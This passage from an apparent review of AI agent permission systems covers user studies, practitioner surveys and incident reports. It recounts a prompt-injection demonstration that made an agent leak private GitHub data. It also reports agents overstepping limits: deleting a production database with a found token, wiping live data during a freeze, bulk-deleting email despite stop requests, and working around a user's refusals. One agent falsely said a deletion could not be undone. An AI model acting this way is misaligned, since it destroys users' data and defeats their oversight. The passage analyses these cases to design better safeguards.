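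The researchers also let the software behind the last version block actions by itself. In 120 attacked runs with each of two small models, harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each model also completed four fewer of the 120 harmless tasks.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared checking an agent's work during a task with checking it only at the end. In the experiment, 48 people supervised agents that sometimes made mistakes. Checking during the task cut completion time by 13.5%, because people caught errors before the agent built more work on them, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. This result is useful for choosing when to review a long piece of work, but it applies less well to permissions, because a later check can't undo a sent email or a leaked password.

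People also seem to need a visible reason to look closely. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent whose code was correct, contained a hidden defect, or visibly failed its checks. They readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling confident in their review. A dangerous command waiting for approval resembles a hidden defect because nothing has gone wrong yet.

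### Why one group blocked 13.6% and another 59.6%

Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's participants blocked 59.6% of overreaches when the assistant asked every time, even though they had no software background. The studies differ in at least five ways that could explain this:

| | Anthropic | Yan, asking every time |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | More than 50 for some testers | 18 |
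| Harmful or excessive requests | One per session | 7 of 18 |
| What the prompt described | A command | An everyday action in plain language |
| Main job | Coding | Judging the assistant's requests |
| Reason to refuse | Clear danger | Nobody requested the action |

The share of bad requests could matter a great deal even to someone who reads every prompt. Suppose a warning sign appears in 80% of bad requests and 5% of good ones. If 7 in 18 requests are bad, a prompt with that sign has a 91% chance of being bad. If 1 in 50 is bad, the chance is 25%. A careful person should still investigate at 25%, so rarity does not excuse approving a clearly dangerous command. But when bad requests are this rare, an odd prompt is more likely to be a false alarm than a real threat.

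Wording probably explains less of the gap than the rarity of harmful requests and divided attention do. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers blocked 45% of harmful requests even with the least informative prompt. Half of the requests they saw were harmful and judging them was the whole task, as in Yan's study. This comparison is only suggestive, because it spans three studies with different requests.

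The overreaches in Yan's study were also easier to refuse for ordinary reasons. A person can turn down a $25 lounge pass because they don't want to pay for it, without noticing that the assistant has exceeded its instructions. The questions before the task may also have put people on guard. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) cites earlier research in which asking about privacy at the start of a study made participants more cautious. Everyone in Yan's study answered the same questions, so this effect would raise all three blocking rates but wouldn't explain the differences between them.

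One experiment could separate three of the causes. Every participant would see 50 prompts, with the same dangerous action near the end. The researchers would vary whether bad requests had been common or rare until then, whether the prompt showed a shell command or a plain description, and whether the participant was coding or only supervising. With about 60 people in each of the eight resulting groups, or 480 in total, the study would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a change in the blocking rate from 14% to 24% due to any one of these factors. Anthropic hired more than twice that many testers. As in tests of automatic reviewers, some of the prompts should be unusual but harmless.

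## Interviews and surveys of users

Experiments can count the bad requests that people approve, but they often leave the reasons unclear. Yan, for example, did not ask participants why they approved so many overreaches after choosing "ask" rules. Interviews and surveys can supply reasons, although people do not always describe their own habits accurately.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 about how they use coding agents and answer permission requests. They then turned the recurring answers into a survey, which 115 practitioners completed. The permission questions went only to the 107 who had noticed an agent asking for permission.

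### What practitioners permit and refuse

| Answer | Request or circumstance | Share of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| | Agent runs in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| | Access has clear bounds | 81.3% |
| | Respondent trusts the tool or its vendor | 57.0% |
| | Safeguards limit risky actions | 55.1% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69.2% |
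| | Request does not fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant | Sensitive data | 61.7% |
| | Email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| | Administrator access | 56.1% |
| | Deleting files | 23.4% |

Respondents were comparing each request with others, so the 98.1% does not mean that nearly everyone would let an agent read any file. A file of passwords is sensitive even if the agent can only read it. Some people may also have unknowingly allowed something they said they would "never" allow. Claude Code's sandbox, for instance, lets commands read most of the computer's files by default, so a command could read saved passwords without triggering a prompt.

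When a prompt appears, 47.7% of respondents said they read it carefully, 33.6% skim it, and 20.6% approve by default. Some said they look mainly at the file name (31.8%) or at the command or title (25.2%). Respondents could choose more than one answer. Most said they take more care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%) and over requests they did not expect (63.6%).

Many also check what the agent does. Of all 115 respondents, 73.9% review its changes, 67.0% look at its logs or displayed reasoning, and 39.1% use another tool or agent to check its work. Reviewing changes can catch a bad edit but not a leaked password, because the leak doesn't change the code.

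### Why the same request gets different answers

The practitioners' decisions depended on the scope and risk of a request, its fit with the task, their familiarity with the agent, the environment, and time pressure. Scope, risk, and fit are sensible grounds because they concern what the agent could do and whether the user wants it done. The environment also matters because a mistake inside a sandbox usually does less damage. In the survey, 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

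Familiarity and time pressure make people check requests less closely, even when the requests are just as dangerous. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another described having three hours to deliver some code, reading none of it, and shipping it once a test worked. Among respondents, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

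People can judge whether a permission request fits the task only if the request is narrow enough. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but the user did not want. Limiting its access to the one project would have prevented those changes.

### Whether the user can undo an action

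Interviewees also considered whether they could recover from a mistake. One questions every deletion request, prefers to delete files personally, and keeps backups and a Git history. This may help explain why far fewer respondents ruled out deletion altogether than ruled out administrator access.

Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts should state whether the user can reverse an action, and how. The command `rm notes.txt` looks the same whether or not Git holds a copy of the file. Someone who approves it believing that a copy exists has agreed only to a temporary loss. The harness could check for a copy before displaying the prompt and give a stronger warning if it found none.

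Such a label would have to account for the agent's other permissions, because a backup offers little protection if the agent can delete the backup too. The label would also be easy to misread, because Git can restore a file but cannot recall an email or undo a password leak.

### Refusing an action or ruling out an approach

One interviewee was debugging with Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several of its requests. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee thought it had found a way around the refusals and could not tell whether its new method respected the limits they had tried to set.

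Users who deny a request often still want the agent to find another method. Suppose the agent doing the receipts job asks to upload a photographed receipt to a text-recognition website, and the user clicks "Deny". The agent could then use a text-recognition program on the user's computer or try a different website. A user who refused for privacy reasons would probably welcome the local program and object to the other website, but a harness that stores only the refused command cannot distinguish between the two alternatives.

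Salerno and colleagues want users to be able to refuse either one action or a whole approach. They point out that Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI already let users approve an action once or for longer. A prompt could offer a similar choice for refusals, such as "not this website" or "do not send receipts to any website".

The broader refusal is harder to enforce. If the user types it as an instruction, it works only if the model follows it. To enforce it in software, the harness must recognise every way a receipt could leave the computer, which is roughly what ConLeash attempts with its absolute limits. A broad refusal can also block the only way to finish the job, so "Deny" should not mean a broad refusal by default.

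### Sharing personal data with an assistant

Wu, Yang and colleagues surveyed 205 people in the US for *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, using vignettes (short invented scenarios). Participants imagined training a personal assistant that might, for example, need a Social Security number to retrieve last year's tax filing. They could answer "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never share".

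The scenarios varied the area of life, the tool receiving the data and the type of data. Each participant answered 20 permission questions, and in five of these the assistant also requested data it did not need.

Participants' choices varied widely by area of life. They chose "always share" for 55.6% of entertainment requests but only 22.2% of financial ones. Within travel, their choices also varied by tool. They chose "always share" for 43.9% of requests involving a calendar and 17.8% of those involving cloud storage, where the assistant would fetch documents such as passport scans.

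People shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they mistakenly thought the task needed it, and still shared it about 38% of the time when they correctly judged it unnecessary. A prompt explaining why the agent requested the data could help in the mistaken cases, but only if the explanation came from a source more reliable than the agent.

On average, more than half of the answers included "ask me next time", which resembles the preference for "ask" rules among Yan's participants.

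### Predicting a person's next answer

Agents may need so many pieces of data that asking the user about each one would defeat the purpose of using an agent. Wu and colleagues argue that software could learn to answer for the user and ask only in uncertain cases, because people's choices are fairly consistent within an area of life and often resemble other people's.

Their system combines two methods. The first gives a language model the person's earlier decisions, along with details such as age and attitude to privacy. The second finds people who made similar choices and uses their answers to predict what the person would choose. The language model receives the second method's most confident predictions as extra examples.

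The combined system predicted 85.1% of choices correctly. Without any of the person's earlier decisions, its accuracy was 66.9%, but adding decisions from one to four scenarios raised this by 10.8 percentage points. Its highest-confidence predictions were correct 94.4% of the time, but these covered only 25.9% of cases.

The results are less impressive when compared with a program that always predicts "share", which would have been right 69.3% of the time because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test were to share. That is slightly better than the system did without any history, although such a program would have overridden every refusal. With full history, the system still wrongly predicted "share" for about 350 of the 2,319 refusals (15.2%).

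The test also used only "always" and "never" answers, so it left out cases where people wanted to decide again. Accuracy was particularly low for some sensitive data, such as payment details (59.1%). Most of those errors were refusals to share data the person would have shared, which are inconvenient but do not expose anything.

### Learning from tired users

The main objection to learning from past approvals is that people may have clicked "Allow" from fatigue or haste. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as proof that a user wants the same decision made automatically.

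Suppose a user would refuse 10 of every 100 requests when attentive, but only 3 of those 10 when tired. A model trained on the tired answers could reproduce them perfectly and still allow 7 requests that the user would have refused when attentive. Once the software allowed those requests without prompting the user, the user would also have fewer chances to correct it.

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns from a developer's decisions. After each decision, the agent updates a score based on 13 properties of a proposed action, including the size of the change and how often the developer approved or refused similar actions. In the paper's demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 run silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 run but appear in a summary, and those below 0.20 wait for the developer. Fixed rules can still block an action whatever its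 score.

Hedwig also infers that a developer wants fewer interruptions if their approval rate is at least 90%. Claude Code users approve more than 90% of prompts overall, so many people could meet that threshold whether or not they read the prompts.

Wu and colleagues propose automating only the confident predictions, sending the rest to the user, and letting people revoke earlier permissions. This does not fully address the objection about fatigue. Someone who always clicks "Allow" is very easy to predict, so their careless approvals could produce confident predictions. Revocation helps only after the user notices a problem.

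Hedwig offers more promising protection because it also records how carefully a developer reviews changes and could give less weight to hasty approvals. But a quick approval isn't always careless, since an experienced developer can recognise a safe command at a glance. Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on invented developers with fixed preferences, so the results don't show what it would learn from someone whose attention declined.

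A safer design could become stricter automatically after a refusal, since refusing usually takes some thought, and become more permissive only when the user explicitly chooses a lasting rule. Progent already treats changes to its rules this way.

Training data could also come from a short session of deliberate choices, as in Wu and colleagues' study. Participants answered questions about privacy beforehand, and every permission question included a warning that the assistant might collect unnecessary data. The 85.1% accuracy is therefore evidence that software can predict deliberate choices, but it may not hold for a log of hurried clicks.

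### Stated care and recorded behaviour

People can explain why they refused a request and what they would never allow, and their answers can expose misunderstandings. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents did, yet 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was really doing what it claimed. Interviewees often based their understanding on the output they could see. But people cannot reliably report how they respond after dozens of prompts, because they won't remember approving a dangerous command they didn't notice.

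Users' accounts of how careful they are can also differ from their recorded behaviour. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read requests carefully. Anthropic's paid testers, who were a different group, stopped only about one dangerous command in seven. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), most of the developers studied said they did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive code, yet none of the 14 participants in the coding sessions mentioned security in their first prompts, and only 2 noticed unstated security problems without help. Self-reports are not always inflated, though. In the early Android research, the share of survey respondents who said they had looked at permissions during their last installation was close to the share researchers observed looking at them. That question concerned one recent event, which is probably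 easier to report accurately than a general habit.

### People who cannot read the code

Software practitioners can usually understand a command if they take the time. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed a wider group of people who create software by describing it to a model and judge the result mainly by running it. The 162 respondents were split equally among non-developers, novices and professional developers.

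The three groups generally agreed that AI-written code could look correct and then misbehave, but they differed more in what they could do about it. Non-developers tended to agree that they sometimes gave up on fixing a program because they couldn't understand the code, while professionals tended to disagree. About 45% of professionals said they always checked code before using it, and the only people who said they never did were non-developers.

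Experience of writing code without AI predicted checking better than the group labels. Once Fawzy and colleagues accounted for that experience and for people's use of AI tools, being a professional no longer made a statistically significant difference. The data are self-reported, and people may have understood "checking" differently.

All three groups tended to agree that they usually run a program once to see whether it works. More than half of the non-developers used AI to make small scripts or automate tasks, so many of these programs probably resemble the receipts program. Running the receipts program once would show whether it produced a spreadsheet. But if it had broad access, it could also copy the user's tax returns to a website during that run without changing the spreadsheet.

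## Incident reports and what each permission design would have stopped

People who lose files to an AI agent sometimes report it in public. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports, published between February 2024 and March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files.

### How agents misused files

Of the 290 reports, 205 came from GitHub issues, where users tell developers about problems. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. In total, 158 reports described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had caused harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then checked its work.

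In the 207 reports of harm or attacks, agents most often overwrote files (44%) or deleted them (39%). In the other 17%, they leaked secrets such as login keys. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss.

Most reports had more than one cause, so the counts below overlap.

| Cause | Reports | Main forms |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130); instruction ignored or lost (56); prompt injection (21) |
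| Harness | 218 | Safeguards that failed (147); fixed rules that did not suit the task (130) |
| User review | 105 | Approvals switched off (80); prompts that did not reveal the effect (31) |

In a typical wrong action, the agent tried to delete a file named `~` without quoting the name. Because `~` also stands for the user's home folder, the command deleted the home folder instead. A sandbox that allowed writing only in the project folder would have limited the damage to the project folder.

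The most common safeguard failure, in 77 reports, was a rule that covered the harness's own file tools but not shell commands. If the harness blocked an agent from opening a file with the built-in tool, the agent could still print the file's contents with the command `cat`, so the rule removed a permission without reducing the agent's authority.

Fixed rules also led users to turn off protection and leave it off. One user of Cursor, a coding tool, disabled delete protection so the agent could delete duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. A delete permission that expired after the clean-up would have restored the protection.

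Approvals were switched off in 80 of the reports, but leaving them on might not have prevented the harm. If users had noticed danger only as often as Anthropic's paid testers did (13.6%), prompts would have stopped about 11 of the 80.

### Approving a script without seeing its effect

One of the 31 reports about uninformative prompts concerns `python3 setup.py`, the command mentioned earlier. It looks routine because a file with that name usually installs a Python project. Unless a sandbox limits the script, a hidden instruction in it could copy login keys or delete documents. To know what they were approving, the user would have to read the script and every other file it loads.

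The researchers' own system, YoloFS, prompts the user when a program tries to open a protected file. If `setup.py` tried to read a login key, the user would see the key's location and could refuse. YoloFS also holds all file changes in a temporary layer. The agent sees what each command changed and can undo those changes, and the user reviews whatever remains before it becomes permanent.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11. With it, the agent noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the changes in the other 3 stayed in the temporary layer, where a user could reject them. No users took part, so the test does not show whether people would have done so. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code completed about as many with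 YoloFS as without it, and needed user input 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9.

YoloFS can hold back changes to files on the user's computer, but not a request that deletes data on someone else's.

### Tokens that allowed more than the task needed

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) is the first-hand account of the GitHub leak described earlier. The company, which sells security tools for agents, created a test account with one public repository and several private ones. It planted an instruction in a public issue and asked Claude Desktop, an app that connects Claude to outside tools, to look at the open issues. The agent's pull request exposed the imaginary user's salary and plans to move to South America.

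Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow". Invariant Labs recommends a rule that limits each session to one repository. The rule would have stopped the agent from opening a private repository after reading the public issue, while letting it fix code in the public one. It would also block legitimate work across two repositories. Because the rule compares the repository named in each call, a tool that searches all repositories at once would need a separate rule.

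In April 2026, an agent used a token that nobody had given it for the task. Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes the incident at his company, PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental businesses. The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, was working in staging, a separate environment for testing. After finding mismatched credentials, it searched for a token to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, found one in an unrelated file and sent the deletion request. The volume held the production database, which customers relied on. Rental businesses opened the next morning without records of their recent bookings.

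Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side. Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, when he had only a three-month-old backup. Abdelwahab reports that Railway later recovered all the data. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says that Railway's tokens could not be limited. Abdelwahab says that Railway offered tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, but that Crane's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab accepts that Railway's set-up process did not make the choice obvious.

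A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion, but Crane presumably needed to manage domains for the live service. Abdelwahab does not mention a token that could change domains but not delete volumes. If none existed, even the narrowest token for the live service could have deleted the database.

A capability system would also have to control the credentials a program finds, because any program that can read a file can use a token saved in it as text.

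Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to volume deletions made through its API, during which users can undo them. Its website already had this delay. Crane wants deletions to require confirmation that an agent cannot give, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the request by text message or email. An agent could type the name itself, so approval through a separate channel would be safer.

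### Instructions that software did not enforce

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act without her approval. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, this approach had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent compacted its context, replacing earlier text with a summary, and lost her instruction. It then started deleting old messages in bulk. Yue sent three messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she stopped it by ending its processes on her computer.

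Yan cites this case as evidence that a plain-language instruction is not necessarily an enforced boundary. The file-misuse study found 28 reports in which an agent lost an instruction from its context. A more obedient model would not solve this problem, because it cannot follow an instruction that is no longer in its context. Read-only access to the mailbox would have lasted through the session, although Yue would have needed to grant more access after approving the suggestions. A revocable capability could also have let her use her phone to cut off the agent's access without relying on the agent to obey.

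Replit's agent deleted a live database in July 2025 despite a similar instruction. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app with it. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* explains that the app, database and agent were all on Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze". The freeze evidently left the agent able to delete data. If the agent had been able to change only a development copy, ignoring the freeze would not have affected the live records.

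The agent also told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion. The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes, and Replit recovered the data. Dhaka Stream quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, saying the deletion "should never be possible". After an incident, an agent's explanation is a poor substitute for logs and documentation. The same is true of the "confession" in Crane's title, which the model wrote in reply to his questions after the deletion.

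### Three actions that automatic review blocked

Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode blocked in its employees' own use of Claude Code:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, the agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of containers that run software together). It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs.
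- An employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a cloud role with full control of the account.

In each case, the agent found a safer method or checked with the user. These examples show that automatic review can catch serious overreach, but Anthropic chose them and does not report how many similar actions got through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its paid testers had poor results, but someone checking one important change may be more careful than someone answering dozens of routine prompts.

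The billing request is hard to handle with ordinary permissions because the agent needs permission to grant access to others. Allowing it to grant only the billing-reader role would have prevented the mistake, but an agent that manages many kinds of account would need a different limit for each request.

### When the attacker is the user

Narrowing an agent's access does not help if the software fails to check whom it is serving. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* describes how attackers took over more than 20,000 Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. They asked it to add their own email addresses to other people's accounts, then requested password resets. Another part of Meta's system should have checked that each address belonged to the account's owner, but the check never ran.

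The assistant had to be able to add recovery addresses to help real owners. A permission derived from the request would also have failed, because the attacker made the request. A capability limited to one account, and issued only after the person had proved ownership, would have prevented the takeovers. Proving ownership is difficult here because people who need account recovery often cannot log in.

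### Matching the cases to permission designs

The first table compares the access each agent had with the access it needed. Some entries for the Anthropic cases are inferences, because Anthropic describes the blocked actions but not the agents' full permissions.

| Case | Authority held | Authority needed | Was anyone asked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub demonstration | Read private repositories and publish in a public one | Read issues in one public repository | By default, unless the user had chosen "Always Allow" |
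| Yue's email | Read and delete messages | Read messages | No, despite her instruction |
| Replit | Delete live data | None over live data during the freeze | Apparently not |
| PocketOS | Control the whole Railway account through a found token | Work in staging | No |
| Anthropic, public upload | Post to a public site | Write to an internal drive | Yes, after the block |
| Anthropic, mass deletion | Stop and delete many jobs on shared computers | Probably control only the task's own jobs | Not clear |
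| Anthropic, cloud role | Grant full control of an account | Grant read-only billing access | Not clear |
| Meta's support assistant | Add a recovery address to any account | Add one to an account the requester owned | No |

The second table gives estimates of whether each design would have prevented the harm. Entries marked "inferred" are judgements based on how the design works, and entries marked "reported" are outcomes that Anthropic describes.

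| Case | Narrower grant | Task-scoped permission | Capability | Automatic review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub demonstration | Inferred: yes, with a read-only token for one repository | Inferred: yes | Inferred: yes, if it covered only that repository's issues | Inferred: probably, since the user had not requested a pull request |
| Yue's email | Inferred: yes, with read-only access | Inferred: yes, since she had requested only suggestions | Inferred: yes, if it could only read | Inferred: possibly, if the reviewer still had her messages |
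| Replit | Inferred: yes, with access only to a development copy | Inferred: yes, if the freeze removed write access | Inferred: yes, if it covered only a development copy | Inferred: probably, if the reviewer could recognise the deletion |
| PocketOS | Inferred: yes, if the token could only change domains | Inferred: yes, if the limits also covered shell commands | Inferred: yes, if the agent could not read the saved token | Inferred: probably, since nobody had requested a deletion |
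| Anthropic, public upload | Inferred: yes, if only the internal drive was reachable | Inferred: yes | Inferred: yes, if it covered only that drive | Reported: blocked |
| Anthropic, mass deletion | Inferred: yes, if limited to the task's own jobs | Inferred: probably, if the system could identify those jobs | Inferred: yes, if it covered only those jobs | Reported: blocked |
| Anthropic, cloud role | Inferred: yes, if the agent could grant only billing roles | Inferred: yes | Inferred: yes, if it could grant only billing access | Reported: blocked |
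| Meta's support assistant | Inferred: no | Inferred: no, because the attacker wrote the request | Inferred: yes, if issued after proof of ownership | Inferred: probably not, because the action matched the request |

There are many "yes" entries partly because of hindsight, since anyone who knows what went wrong can describe a permission that would have blocked it. Before the incident, somebody would have had to choose that permission and accept that it would also block some work. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do, so he needed clearer information as well as the option of a narrower token.

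The verdicts also assume that the protective software works as intended. Some incidents in 2026 came from misconfigured sandboxes.

### Why reported incidents cannot give a rate

Researchers can't use public reports to calculate how often agents cause harm, because the reports don't include the total number of sessions or the number of harmful sessions that went unreported. The mix of causes also varies widely with the source of the reports. Prompt injection contributed to 21 of the 290 file-misuse reports (7%), while the root cause behind prompt injection accounts for 82 of the 199 incidents (41%) in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026).

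The two collections measure different things. Users wrote many of the file-misuse reports after ordinary mistakes, whereas 89 of the 199 incidents in the second collection are attacks that researchers demonstrated on products. Only 72 caused harm in real use. The second collection assigns one root cause to each incident, while the first allows several. Neither percentage is the chance that an agent will encounter an attack. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 incidents, similarly states that its categories do not estimate real-world risk.

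Rates calculated from these reports could be misleading. Approvals were switched off in 80 of the 290 reports (28%), and Anthropic says that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts bypassed. If both figures described the same sessions, a session without prompts would be (80 ÷ 0.25) ÷ (210 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 1.14 times as likely to lead to a report as one with prompts. The true ratio could be much higher or lower, because the reports cover 13 products over two years and some may not mention that approvals were off. Sessions without prompts may also be longer or involve less important files.

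Public reports probably undercount leaks relative to deleted files, because victims can't report a theft they don't know about. Among the file-misuse reports that recorded whether the affected user was aware, 8% involved a user who never realised what had happened. Security researchers reported these cases, most of which involved stolen credentials.

Dangerous permissions can also go unreported when they cause no harm. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team of three developers who had disabled approvals for agents that could reach live databases. Two of the agents deleted tables from live systems. Both tables were temporary, and the developers intended to rebuild them, so their company did not treat the deletions as security incidents. The same permissions could have destroyed important data during another task.

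Harm that restricted permissions prevent is even harder to count. If a read-only token stops an attack like the GitHub one, the only trace may be an error in a log. Anthropic can describe its three blocked actions because its classifier recorded the agent's attempts. An agent without access to those systems might never have tried, leaving nothing to report. Published success stories are therefore likely to favor designs that block an action at the last moment over those that remove access beforehand.
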